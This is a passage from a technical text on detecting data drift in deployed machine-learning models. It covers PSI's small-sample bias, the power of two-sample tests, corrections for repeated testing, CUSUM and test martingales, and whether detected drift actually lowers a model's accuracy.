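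A larger reference dataset helps only up to a point. With 500 current cases, increasing the reference data from 500 to 100,000 cases lowers the threshold from 0.086 to 0.061, and adding more makes almost no difference. Karasan and Hekimoğlu found the same limit in simulations of PSI-based tests. When they shifted a normally distributed feature by a quarter of its standard deviation, the test detected the shift 96% of the time with 1,000 cases on each side, but slightly less than half the time with 1,000 on one side and 200 on the other.

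At the other end of the table, two datasets of a million cases each differ significantly if their cumulative shares differ by a fifth of a percentage point anywhere. Du Pisanie and colleagues write that a typical South African bank can score more than 10,000 customers a month for a new product, and that a large lender often rescores millions of existing accounts monthly to set its loss provisions. No two months' customers are exactly alike, so with enough of them the test will always reject the null hypothesis. Du Pisanie's team thinks this is why credit analysts rarely use classical tests.

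### Why small samples inflate PSI

Because no term of PSI is negative, random differences between two samples can only push the total up. A short derivation gives the amount, assuming that the two samples are independent and that each bin has the same true share p in both periods:

1. When the observed shares c and r are both close to p, ln(c / r) is approximately (c − r) / p. Each bin therefore contributes about (c − r)² / p.
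2. Sampling error gives c a variance of p(1 − p) / n and r a variance of p(1 − p) / m. The average of (c − r)² is the sum of the two, p(1 − p) × (1/n + 1/m).
3. Dividing by p leaves (1 − p) × (1/n + 1/m) for each bin. The shares p add up to 1, so over B bins the terms (1 − p) add up to B − 1.

With no change at all, PSI therefore averages (B − 1) × (1/n + 1/m). Its whole distribution is approximately (1/n + 1/m) times a chi-squared variable with B − 1 degrees of freedom, which also gives the 5% threshold. For ten bins and 10,000 reference cases, the values are:

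| Current cases | Average PSI with no change | Value that 5% of windows exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.181 | 0.340 |
| 100 | 0.091 | 0.171 |
| 200 | 0.046 | 0.086 |
| 500 | 0.019 | 0.036 |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.019 |

With 100 current cases, more than a third of windows would exceed the conventional 0.1 threshold by chance. The approximation is slightly too low for small samples, because the logarithm grows steeply as a bin becomes nearly empty. When Potgieter and colleagues simulated 50 borrowers in ten categories, 24% of windows reached 0.25, while the approximation predicts 19%. Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend at least 400 cases in each dataset before relying on the approximation.

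When the population has changed, chance variation adds to the true PSI. Potgieter and colleagues simulated a change with a true PSI of 0.1. With 50 borrowers in ten categories, 55% of the simulated datasets reached a PSI of 0.25, because chance adds about 0.18 on average and brings the typical value to 0.28. With 200 borrowers, only 4% reached 0.25 for the same population change.

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, found an even stronger effect on census data. Singh drew 30 daily batches from the reference distribution, so there was no drift, and set the alarm at a PSI of 0.2 with ten bins. The alarm went off on 29 days with 100 cases a day, on about 12 days with 150, and on fewer than two with 200. By the chi-squared formula, sampling error in ten well-filled bins would push a feature past 0.2 less than once in a thousand windows of 150 cases. The data have 14 features, which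 multiplies the chances of a false alarm, but most of the excess probably comes from rare categories that leave some bins almost empty.

With fixed bins, the Population Stability Index (PSI) falls towards its true value as the sample grows, and that value is zero if nothing has changed. Minitab's *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)*, a help page for statistical software, mistakenly states that PSI tends to increase with sample size and that larger thresholds may therefore suit large samples.

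Replacing the fixed cutoffs with chi-squared thresholds keeps the false alarm rate near 5%, but tests on small samples still miss many real shifts. In Karasan and Hekimoğlu's simulation, PSI detected the quarter-standard-deviation shift 32% of the time with 200 cases on each side and 57% of the time with 400. The Jensen-Shannon divergence detected it 27% of the time with 200 cases. Its false alarm rate at that sample size was also lower, 4.3% against 5.6% for PSI, so its threshold was in effect stricter, which explains at least part of its lower power.

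### Detection rates in *Failing Loudly*

For images there is no simple formula for power, and researchers have to measure it. The standard reference is still *Failing Loudly*, the study of MNIST and CIFAR-10 whose representations the previous section described. Rabanser and colleagues altered the test images and compared between 10 and 10,000 of them with unaltered validation images. They used ten kinds of shift:

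- random noise at three strengths
- rotation, sideways movement and zoom, combined, at three strengths
- adversarial changes, which are small alterations computed to make a classifier fail
- removal of images from one class
- two mixtures of altered images and changed class frequencies

They applied the alterations to 10%, 50% or 100% of the images, repeated each experiment on five random splits of the data, and tested at the 5% level. The detection rates, averaged over all the shifts, were:

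| Method | 10 images | 200 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on the classifier's scores | 19% | 51% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD on images compressed by an untrained autoencoder | 20% | 45% | 61% | not run |
| KS tests on raw pixels | 3% | 41% | 54% | 72% |
| Domain classifier | 1% | 28% | 51% | 67% |

The best method overall, KS tests on the classifier's scores, missed about half of the shifts with 200 images and a fifth with 10,000. The domain classifier did badly with few images, partly because it needs half of them for training. Tests on raw pixels did worse because of the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% level by the number of tests. The correction raises the gap each KS test needs to detect a shift by about a quarter with ten class scores and by about two thirds with MNIST's 784 pixels.

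The averages of 51% and 79% depend heavily on which shifts the researchers chose to include, so an operator who expects a particular kind of change can learn little from them. With 200 images, the best method detected the strongest rotations and movements 77% of the time, but the weakest noise and the removal of a class only 7% of the time, barely above its false alarm rate. With 10,000 images, it always detected the strongest rotations and detected the missing class 70% of the time, but it still detected the weakest noise only 10% of the time.

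Shifts that touched only a tenth of the images were hard to detect. The best method detected 28% of them with 200 images and 66% with 10,000, compared with 70% and 86% when every image changed. These shifts are harder to detect because, when only a tenth of the cases change, no cumulative share in the KS formula can move by more than ten percentage points, however extreme the new values are. The gap is a tenth of what it would be if every case had changed in the same way, so the test needs about a hundred times as many cases. For this situation, Rabanser and colleagues suggest outlier detection, which examines each case separately instead of comparing whole datasets.

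### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) extends these results to other kinds of data and much larger datasets. It first reproduced the KS and MMD detection rates of *Failing Loudly* to within three to five percentage points on average, then injected artificial changes into a table of 137.5 million rows from the online retailer Trendyol. The older study was limited to 1,000 cases, but a version of MMD whose computing time grows only in proportion to the number of rows could handle this table. When the changes were strong, it detected 80% of the drifted sections and raised false alarms on 3% of the others. When the changes altered at most 0.57% of the rows, neither this test nor the other distributed test worked reliably, and the paper leaves open whether better thresholds would help.

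Their KS test failed for a different reason, which more rows can't fix. It raised an alarm on every section of the table, with or without drift, because some columns behaved like identification numbers. The values in those columns differed between the reference and current samples only because of how the team had drawn the samples.

*Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026) measured how detection weakens as the affected share shrinks, using seven datasets and windows of 500 cases. It reports ROC-AUC, the probability that a window containing anomalies gets a higher drift score than a clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. When 10% of the cases were anomalous, MMD scored at least 0.93 on every dataset. When only 2% were anomalous (ten cases per window), MMD and the domain classifier both averaged 0.60. The 10% result is hard to compare with the one in *Failing Loudly*, which looks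 much worse, because ROC-AUC doesn't require a threshold and the anomalies may have been more distinct than slightly noisy images.

Small windows can be enough when every case has changed. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and tested them on others. One classifier's accuracy fell from 98% to 84%. The Cramér-von Mises test detected this shift at a consistently high rate with windows of only 16 images, while a test based on the Hellinger distance, which compares binned shares, needed larger windows. The reported rates cover only shifted windows, so a detector with a loose threshold would also score well. Methods that judged one image at a time did much worse, flagging at least 83% of images from the original collection in order to catch 95% of those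 from the new one.

The best test still depends on the kind of change. *ASK-NN* (2026) proposes a test for text based on each document's nearest neighbours. On artificial data where only the mean moved, it was less powerful than MMD or Hotelling's T² test, which compares averages directly. Recent benchmarks have made large-scale testing practical, but they also confirm that weak or sparse changes are hard to detect, as older work found.

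### Statistical significance and size of effect

A p-value depends on both the size of a change and the amount of data. When the share of men among du Pisanie and colleagues' 100,000 customers rose from 50% to 50.5%, the p-value was 0.0015, but the effect size was only 0.01, a tenth of the level the researchers consider important. The p-value would rise to about 0.025 if the test also allowed for sampling error in the 100,000 original customers.

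The same thing happens in medical data. *Assessing the representativeness of large medical data using population stability index* (Lu, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared US cancer patients by age, sex and type of cancer, with about 240,000 to 310,000 patients in each year. Chi-squared tests found significant differences between most pairs of years, even after a correction for the number of comparisons. Lu and colleagues also computed Cramér's V, which for two datasets is √(χ² / N), where N is the total number of cases. Dividing by N removes the effect of sample size, and V lies between 0 and 1. V never exceeded 0.09, and they count anything up to 0.2 as small. For example, the share of men rose from 48.0% in 2018 to 48.4% in 2019. Calculated from their counts, this difference has a p-value of about 0.001 and a V of 0.004.

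A change that matters can produce a small V. If a group triples from 0.5% to 1.5% of applicants, V is only 0.05. If a lender's losses are concentrated in that group, the change in the group's share is more informative than any average over all groups.

A confidence interval shows both the size of a change and its uncertainty. For the 100,000 customers, the 95% interval for the share of men is 50.2% to 50.8%. It excludes 50%, so the change is significant, but every value in it is close to 50%. In the lender's earlier week of 100 applicants, 23 were in band C and the p-value was 0.48. The interval for band C's share is about 15% to 31%, which includes both the old share of 20% and a rise to 30%. With that week's data, the lender couldn't rule out a large shift and would be wrong to record the result as evidence of stability.

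Potgieter and colleagues also prioritize the size of the change, proposing to test it against a tolerance. They show how a tolerance limits the effect on an average outcome. If no band's share moves by more than five percentage points and each band keeps its error rate, the lender's overall error rate can change by at most 0.05 × (5% + 10% + 20%), or 1.75 points. But their recommended formula shrinks the tolerance as the sample grows. At its standard setting, with ten equal categories, it allows a shift of three percentage points for 100 borrowers and 0.03 points for a million. With a large sample, the test can again detect trivial changes, which the method was supposed to prevent, so a bank with a large portfolio would do better to fix the tolerance according to the losses it can accept.

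*Failing Loudly* reports two real changes that its tests detected but that did no harm. The first is the slant of the sixes in MNIST's training images, described earlier. When Rabanser and colleagues tested the sixes separately, the p-value was 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, although people can hardly see the difference. The second is in COIL-100, a collection of photographs of 100 objects from all sides. The researchers used views from 0 to 175 degrees as the reference and views from 180 to 355 degrees as the current data. The tests detected this shift, and correctly found none when the angles were shuffled, but the classifier recognised the objects equally well from the other side. The inputs had changed a lot, so measuring the size of the change would not have shown that it was harmless.

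Rabanser and colleagues had the labels, so they could tell that these shifts were harmless. For a deployed model, they suggest labelling only the cases that a domain classifier most confidently assigns to the current window, and checking the model's accuracy on those. In their experiments, this meant labelling between 0.1% and 1% of the cases. But the selected cases are the least typical of the reference data, so the model's accuracy on them may be lower than on the window as a whole.

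## How often does a monitor that tests every day raise a false alarm?

A lender that tests 50 features every day at the 5% level should expect 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 false alarms a day, even if its applicants never change. If the features are independent, at least one false alarm occurs on about 92% of days (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). Real features are usually correlated. For example, applicants with high incomes tend to ask for larger loans. Correlation leaves the average at 2.5 a day but concentrates the false alarms on fewer days, with more of them on each.

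The chance of a false alarm also grows over time. A single daily test at the 5% level has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days. Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance*, put the chance at 98% for 81 independent tests. They also simulated testing a growing sample after every observation from the 20th to the 100th. Because these tests share data, consecutive results mostly agree, and the chance drops to 23%, still more than four times the intended 5%. Farran notes in *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) that repeating an ordinary test indefinitely will eventually produce a false alarm, however stable the model is.

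### Corrections for many tests

With 50 features, the Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold for each test from 0.05 to 0.05/50 = 0.001. This keeps the chance of any false alarm on a given day to at most 5%, whether or not the features are correlated. But the lender tests every day, and at 5% a day the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is about 79%. To keep that chance to at most 5% for the whole month, the lender has to divide 0.05 by 1,500, the total number of tests over the 30 days.

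Stricter thresholds cost power. Suppose the lender receives 200 applications a day and the true share of band C rises from 20% to 30%:

| What the lender limits to 5% | Threshold per test | Chance of detecting the rise on a given day |
|---|---|---|
| A false alarm in one test | 0.05 | 90% |
| Any false alarm in one day | 0.001 | 59% |
| Any false alarm in 30 days | 0.00003 | 29% |

Strict thresholds also take more computation. A permutation test with 100 shuffles gives p-values in steps of 0.01, so a threshold of 0.00003 requires more than 30,000 shuffles.

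A false discovery rate correction loses less power than Bonferroni because it allows some false alarms, as long as they are a small share of all alarms on average. In the usual version, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, the analyst sorts the 50 p-values and compares the smallest with 0.001, the next with 0.002, and so on up to 0.05. The analyst then finds the last p-value that is no larger than its threshold, and flags the feature it belongs to and all those before it. If the four smallest p-values are 0.0005, 0.0015, 0.0028 and 0.0035 and the rest are above 0.05, Benjamini-Hochberg flags four features, while Bonferroni flags only one.

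Limiting the share of alarms that are false to 5% helps staff see which features have changed after a real shift, but it doesn't correct for testing every day. When no feature has drifted, every alarm is false, so the limit keeps the chance of any alarm to 5% a day. Over 30 days, the chance of at least one false alarm can still reach 79%.

### Thirty days of simulated monitoring

Singh's 30-day simulation on census data, which showed how small batches inflate PSI, also tested other detectors and included a gradual shift in people's ages. The table shows the average number of days with a false alarm, and the share of drifted days that each detector flagged with 200 cases a day.

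| Detector | False alarm days, 50 cases a day | 100 cases | 200 cases | 500 cases | Flagged, ages up 5 years | Flagged, ages up 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI above 0.2 | 30 | 29 | 1.6 | 0 | 40% | 84% |
| KS test | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 30% | 90% |
| Domain classifier | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0% | 46% |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0% | 0% |

Singh advises against using PSI with fewer than about 200 cases a day. With 300 or more, PSI raised no false alarms. MMD raised no alarms in either situation and never detected the change in age, which Singh attributes to its default kernel.

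The KS test's false-alarm record looks too good, because at the 5% level even a single test would raise an average of 1.5 false alarms in 30 days, and 14 independent tests, one per feature, would raise at least one on about 15 of those days. Singh reports that a Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms and made the detectors less sensitive. However, the paper's detailed results are identical with and without the correction at every batch size, and they include no detection rates for the corrected tests. The software may have applied a correction in both cases. The arithmetic above shows that a correction reduces power, but this simulation doesn't measure the loss.

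### Control charts and CUSUM

Factories have long measured the same quantity day after day, and engineers developed control charts to monitor it. The standard chart plots one value a day and raises an alarm when the value is more than three standard deviations from its mean in a stable period. For normally distributed values, this happens by chance on 0.27% of days, so false alarms are about 370 days apart on average, an interval engineers call the average run length. With 50 independent charts, a false alarm occurs about every eight days.

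The three-sigma chart is slow to detect small shifts. If the mean moves by one standard deviation, the chart takes 44 days on average to raise an alarm. Some engineers add rules about suspicious runs of values within the limits, but *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an open textbook, warns that such rules make false alarms much more frequent and recommends charts that accumulate evidence over time.

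The best known of these is the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM. Each day's value is first converted to z, its distance from the stable mean in standard deviations, and then added to a running total S:

S today = max(0, S yesterday + z − k)

The allowance k, usually 0.5, pulls the total back towards zero while nothing has changed. The chart raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h, often 5. A second total does the same for decreases. For a lender with 100 applications a day, band C's share has a mean of 20% and a standard deviation of 4 points:

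| Day | Band C's share | z | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 26% | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 22% | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 27% | 1.75 | 2.50 |
| 5 | 25% | 1.25 | 3.25 |
| 6 | 26% | 1.50 | 4.25 |
| 7 | 26% | 1.50 | 5.25 |

CUSUM raises an alarm on day 7, although no single day came near the three-sigma limit of 32%. With these settings, according to the statistical software company SigmaXL, false alarms are 465 days apart on average, and CUSUM detects a shift of one standard deviation in about 10 days. It therefore raises fewer false alarms than the three-sigma chart and detects small shifts sooner. The three-sigma chart is faster for a sudden jump of four standard deviations, since it usually raises an alarm on the same day.

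Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration tested both charts on medical images (Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues, 2024, *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control*). They used a neural network to reduce each image to a short list of numbers, and charted its distance from the average training image. Simpler measures such as mean brightness could not separate chest X-rays from other scans. In a simulation with 100 chest X-rays a day, the share of images that did not belong rose from 0–1% to 3–5%, and the monitor detected the rise within two days. Two-sample tests usually do much worse when so few cases change, but a scan of the wrong kind is also much easier to recognise than a slightly noisy image.

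Raising the limit h reduces false alarms but delays detection. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of fairness monitoring for clinical risk models, tried limits of 4, 6 and 8 standard deviations in 48 simulated runs, and none of them detected the change in every run. In one group of patients, the strictest limit eliminated false alarms but delayed detection, and a degraded model would have kept scoring patients in the meantime. The study recommends no default limit and instead advises operators to decide in advance how often they can accept a false alarm, then set the limit using stable data from their own patients.

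Ackerman and colleagues used a change point model, which also estimates when the change happened. After each new observation, the model splits the history at every possible point, compares the data before and after each split, and keeps the largest difference. A longer history has more possible splits, which makes a large difference more likely to appear by chance, so the alarm threshold rises over time to keep the false alarm rate constant.

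A monitor with a constant daily false alarm rate will eventually raise a false alarm. If its average run length (the mean time until a false alarm) is 370 days, it has a 63% chance of raising one within the first year.

### Test martingales

A test martingale limits the chance of a false alarm over the model's whole lifetime. It tracks the wealth of a gambler who bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed, at odds that would be fair if the hypothesis were true. Suppose the gambler starts with $1, and this wealth is multiplied by 1.5 for each applicant in band C and by 0.875 for each applicant in any other band. If band C's share is still 20%, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.875 = 1, so the gambler can't expect to gain. If the share has risen to 30%, the wealth typically grows by almost 3% per applicant and reaches $20 after a little over 100 applicants.

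The lender raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α, which is $20 for α = 5%. If nothing has changed, the probability that this ever happens is at most α. If a gambler who planned to stop at $20 got there more than 5% of the time, their average final wealth would exceed 0.05 × $20 = $1, the amount they started with, which is impossible with fair bets. This bound, known as Ville's inequality, holds however long the monitoring continues, so the lender can check the wealth after every applicant without further correction. An e-process generalizes this wealth record and has the same bound.

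*Who Drifted* (2026) monitored scores that language models gave to other models' answers. A conventional test on a rolling window raised false alarms on 75% of the streams without drift in one dataset and 67% in another, compared with 3% for an e-process.

But a simple gambler reacts slowly to late changes. After 1,000 applicants with no drift, the gambler in the example typically has less than a hundred-billionth of a dollar. If the share then rises to 30%, it takes about 900 more applicants to get back to $1. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) solves this by dividing the initial dollar among many gamblers who start at different times and hold cash until then. In its simulations of a shift of one standard deviation, an earlier method needed 24 observations to detect an immediate change, but 216 when the change came after 4,000 stable observations.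 With the divided stake, the delay grew by only two to four observations each time the stable period became 2.7 times as long.

Liu and colleagues prove that some such growth is unavoidable for any monitor that limits its lifetime chance of a false alarm. CUSUM avoids it by having no such limit, so it will eventually raise a false alarm. *E-detectors*, a framework by Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), also drops the lifetime limit, but it uses bets, with a new gambler bringing a fresh stake each round. If every round adds $1 and the bets are fair, the total winnings can't on average exceed the money put in, so an alarm set at $370 comes after at least 370 rounds on average. For a lender whose staff can investigate an alarm in an afternoon, one false alarm a year may be acceptable in exchange for faster detection. A lifetime limit makes more sense when each alarm triggers an expensive rebuild.

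The examples so far treat the reference distribution as known exactly. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, show how to set fair odds when it comes from a sample. Nine reference incomes divide the income scale into ten intervals, and without drift the first new applicant is equally likely to fall into any of them. If that applicant falls into the third interval, the interval is probably wide, so the chance that the next one does too is 2/11, against 1/11 for each of the others. In general, with n reference cases, the probability that new case number t falls into a given interval is:

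(1 + number of earlier new cases in that interval) / (n + t)

Kuang and Xia also prove that a small reference sample permanently limits a monitor's power to detect drift. With 100 reference cases and a normally distributed feature that shifts by a quarter of its standard deviation, no method with this guarantee for every distribution can detect the shift more than about 80% of the time, even if it runs forever. Detection also depends on the choice of bet. When only the spread of the data changed, bets on values being higher or lower than before almost never won, while bets on extreme values almost always detected the change within 1,000 observations.

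With 50 features, the lender can give each feature its own gambler with 2 cents and raise an alarm when the gamblers' combined wealth reaches $20. The guarantee still holds, but if only one feature drifts, its gambler has to multiply its 2 cents by 1,000 instead of 20. In the example, that takes about 245 applicants instead of about 106.

### Seasons, weekly cycles and similar neighbours

These guarantees assume that cases are independent and that their distribution stays constant until a real change. Weekly cycles violate the second assumption. Suppose band C makes up 18% of applicants on weekdays and 25% at weekends, which averages 20% over the week. A lender that receives 500 applications a day and tests each day against the 20% average will get an alarm on more than three quarters of weekend days and about a fifth of weekdays, even though the weekly pattern never changes. Tests based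 on betting fail too, because a bettor who learns the weekly pattern can accumulate large winnings without any drift.

As with the clinic's winters, the lender can use a seasonal reference window and compare each Saturday with earlier Saturdays. Yearly cycles need a long history, since a lender with two years of data has only two Januaries from which to estimate how much Januaries normally differ. Windows that cover whole weeks remove the weekly cycle without a separate reference for each day, but the lender has to wait longer for a result.

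Dependence between neighbouring cases makes random variation larger than the tests assume. If, in an extreme case, every application is submitted five times, 500 records contain information about only 100 people. The shares then vary 2.2 times as much as the test allows for, and a test at the 5% level raises a false alarm 38% of the time. Applicants who come through the same broker or marketing campaign have a similar but milder effect.

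Prati and de Faria measured how much the order of cases affects detectors of label shift and concept drift. They set the alarm thresholds on shuffled data, then ran the detectors on the data in its original order, without adding artificial change. On two data streams, 68% to 99% of runs ended in an alarm. Correcting for dependence between cases, estimated from a short warm-up period, reduced this only to 56–74%. Thresholds set on data in the original order removed the unwanted alarms, but the detectors then missed nearly all the changes the researchers introduced. Dependence explains only some of these alarms, because the streams also contained real drift.

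For permutation tests, analysts can shuffle blocks of neighbouring cases, such as whole weeks, instead of single cases. This preserves the resemblance between neighbours if the blocks are longer than the dependence lasts, but it leaves few blocks to shuffle. When the lender compares one week with four reference weeks, any of the five could have been the "current" one, so the p-value can't fall below 1/5. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 reference weeks. The weeks must also be interchangeable, and a steady trend would prevent that.

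For a control chart, the simplest remedy is to calculate the standard deviation from the daily values of a stable period. If band C's daily share had a standard deviation of 6 points in that period, the lender should use 6, even though the formula for 100 independent applicants gives 4. This accounts for similarity among applicants on the same day, but not for dependence between days.

### Alarm fatigue

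Frequent false alarms make staff stop paying attention. Suppose a lender's applicants change three times a year and the monitor detects each change. If it also raises a false alarm on 5% of days, the lender gets about 18 false alarms a year, and only one alarm in seven is real. If the monitor tested the lender's 50 features without correcting for the number of tests, it would raise an alarm almost every day, and the lender could not pick out the real ones.

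*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources, including academic papers and tool websites. Fifteen sources reported problems with alert quality and thresholds, and 19 offered at least a partial remedy, such as thresholds that adapt to the data. The review still lists repeated and false alerts as unsolved problems, along with how to set thresholds in a principled way and how to merge alerts that come from the same failure. Nine sources reported difficulty telling drift from seasonal variation or noise, which the review also lists as unsolved. Software usually sends alerts automatically, but people still do much of the threshold setting and investigation, so making monitors more sensitive often adds work without improving the response.

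There is little evidence on how often monitors raise false alarms in real use. Of the 78 sources in the review that presented a method or tool, 45 did not formally evaluate it and only nine evaluated it in live operation. Naveed and colleagues recommend checking thresholds on later data than those used to set them, and adjusting the thresholds according to which alarms staff confirm or dismiss. They also recommend examining a sample of cases that raised no alarm, because dismissed alarms cannot reveal the changes a monitor missed.

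## Does detected drift mean that the model has become worse?

Even when a drift alarm is correct, the model may predict as well as before. Suppose the lender's applicants shift from 50/30/20 across bands A, B and C to 60/10/30. PSI is then 0.28, above the level at which banks customarily consider rebuilding a model. If the model's error rate within each band stays the same, its overall error rate is 0.60 × 5% + 0.10 × 10% + 0.30 × 20% = 10.0%, only half a percentage point higher than before. The earlier shift to 40/30/30 had a PSI of 0.063, which counts as stable, but raised the error rate by 1.5 percentage points.

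| Shares of A / B / C | PSI | Customary reading | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 30 / 20 (reference) | 0 | stable | 9.5% |
| 40 / 30 / 30 | 0.063 | stable | 11.0% |
| 60 / 30 / 10 | 0.088 | stable | 8.0% |
| 60 / 10 / 30 | 0.28 | consider rebuilding | 10.0% |
| 68 / 3 / 29 | 0.71 | consider rebuilding | 9.5% |

With shares of 68/3/29, PSI is almost three times the rebuilding threshold and the error rate has not changed at all. Changes in different bands can't cancel out in PSI, but they can in the error rate. If e is a band's error rate, and c and r are its current and reference shares, then:

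change in error rate = Σ (c − r) × e

A move into an easy band offsets a move into a hard one. Most of the PSI of 0.28 comes from band B, which lost two thirds of its share. Half of the lost share moved to band A, which lowers error by 0.5 points, and half moved to band C, which raises it by 1.0.

The share of applicants who change bands limits how much the error rate can rise. In the shift to 40/30/30, a tenth of the applicants changed bands, so the error rate could rise by at most 0.10 × (20% − 5%) = 1.5 points. It rose by the full 1.5 points because they all moved from the easiest band to the hardest. In the shift to 60/10/30, a fifth changed bands, so the limit was 3 points. But the lender needs each band's current error rate to calculate these limits, and the application forms don't contain it. If the lender knows nothing about the error rates, the limits are 10 and 20 points, which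 are too high to be useful.

### Harmful and harmless shifts

Like Dolin and colleagues, Podkopaev and Ramdas want monitors to raise alarms only for harmful shifts (*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, 2021). *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) takes the same approach. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the lender's shift to 40/30/30 is harmful and the shift to 60/10/30 is harmless.

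When raising alarms, Podkopaev and Ramdas consider this distinction more important than the one between covariate shift and label shift. They simulate a label shift in which one of two classes falls from 70% of cases to 30%. Because the classes hardly overlap, the best model's error rate rises only from about 2% to 3%. In another simulation, the classes overlap more and the rarer class makes up 25% of cases. The error rate doubles from about 13% to 26% if that class's share rises to 75%, but drops to about 9% if the share falls to 10%.

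Whether drift does harm also depends on the model. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small neural network on clean handwritten digits, then tested it on blurred digits, digits with a zigzag line across them, and digits moved sideways. Only the sideways movement consistently raised the error rate by more than their tolerance of ten percentage points, although it looks like the mildest change to a person. A network trained on digits in varied positions might have stayed within that tolerance.

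Whether drift makes a model worse also depends on how performance is measured. For photographs with added fog, the researchers measured how often a model's set of possible labels contained the right one. Only the thickest fog consistently lowered this rate by more than five percentage points. When they made the sets larger, the same foggy images lowered the rate less.

### How well do drift scores predict lost accuracy?

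The most favourable evidence for a link between drift and lower accuracy comes from image classifiers. *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?* (2020) measured how far many test sets were from the training data using the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of image features. The rank correlation between distance and accuracy was about −0.91 for both digits and natural images, so a larger distance nearly always went with lower accuracy.

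Even a correlation this strong allows large errors in individual cases. *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error* (2023) tested one classifier on many altered versions of CIFAR-10. Two versions had almost the same Fréchet distance, 223.4 and 224.0, but the classifier was right on 61% of one and 47% of the other. Another pair with nearly equal MMD had accuracies of 67% and 48%. These are selected pairs, so they don't rule out a correlation across the whole range, but they show that an operator who knows only the distance could be wrong about accuracy by 14 points or more.

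Calibration can help when future changes resemble past ones. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021) compared distances with other scores and found that, after calibration on some artificial image alterations, most of these measures reliably predicted accuracy on other artificial alterations. Operators of deployed models rarely have labelled examples of the changes to come.

In results from 2026, the relationship between drift and performance varies by application. In *DriftGuard* (2026), a study of supply-chain forecasting, larger shifts brought larger errors, as expected. The average forecast error rose from 4.8% to 12.6% with a mild shift and to 21.7% with a severe one. By contrast, *Detecting the Machine* (2026) tested detectors of AI-written text that had learned from ChatGPT's output, and found that they tended to lose less performance on text from language models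 further from ChatGPT. This was true for all three distance measures it used.

*Characterizing Cross-Relay Generalization Failure in Machine Learning-Based Power System Protection* (2026) applied models trained to recognise faults at one point in a power grid to another point. Across 56 such transfers, a larger MMD went with fewer false alarms (a correlation of −0.38) and more missed faults (0.35), and the rank correlations were even weaker. These figures are rough because they come from a single training run with overlapping pairs. The paper's explanation, which applies more widely, is that a model that wrongly flags almost everything as a fault may give all those cases similar internal representations, and this can lower the MMD while the error rate is high.

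Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, tested whether monitors can tell harmful shifts from harmless ones. They used 14 datasets and two models that predict from tables without task-specific training. Seven of the shifts lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points, which they counted as harmful. They set each monitor to raise false alarms on 5% of batches without any shift. Averaged over the seven datasets in each group, the monitors raised alarms this often:

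| Monitor | Harmless shifts | Harmful shifts |
|---|---|---|
| MMD | 83% | 94% |
| Black box shift detection on class probabilities | 53% | 88% |
| Model's confidence in its top prediction | 55% | 95% |
| CALD, the researchers' own method, with the better model | 43% | 95% |

MMD detected nearly all the harmful shifts, but it raised alarms almost as often on the harmless ones. On a dataset of adult incomes, accuracy rose by 9.4 points after the shift, yet MMD raised an alarm on every batch. The model's confidence separated harmful from harmless shifts better than MMD did, though it too raised an alarm on every batch of the income data. CALD briefly retrains part of the model to contradict its original predictions on current data while staying correct on labelled reference cases. It did best overall, but gave false alarms on every batch of two datasets with harmless shifts.

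These figures depend on the 4.8-point boundary, which reflects the statistical precision of the accuracy estimates, not the consequences of errors. Two of the "harmless" shifts reduced accuracy by 4.4 and 4.5 points, and many operators would want to know about drops of that size.

Nguyen and colleagues also prove that monitors of this kind can't perfectly separate drift that lowers accuracy from drift that doesn't. The change in accuracy depends only on how much data moves into or out of the region where the model makes mistakes, but a monitor of the inputs also reacts to movement elsewhere. For example, when the COIL-100 objects were photographed from the other side, the inputs changed a lot without entering such a region.

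### Chest X-rays and the arrival of COVID-19

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied a natural example of drift in 239,235 chest X-rays of 78,542 patients, taken between 2016 and 2020 in a hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. They used a neural network to detect 14 findings, such as pneumonia. When COVID-19 arrived in March 2020, a previously uncommon pattern of cloudy areas in both lungs became frequent, and patients with other illnesses stayed away.

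The researchers compared pairs of 500-image windows, each drawn from about 30 days of X-rays, with a month between them. They used MMD on three representations: a compressed version of the images, the network's 14 outputs, and both together. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the network scores an image with a given finding above one without it, averaged over the findings. AUROC hardly changed during the first wave, but the combined drift test detected the wave's start and end, though with a delay.

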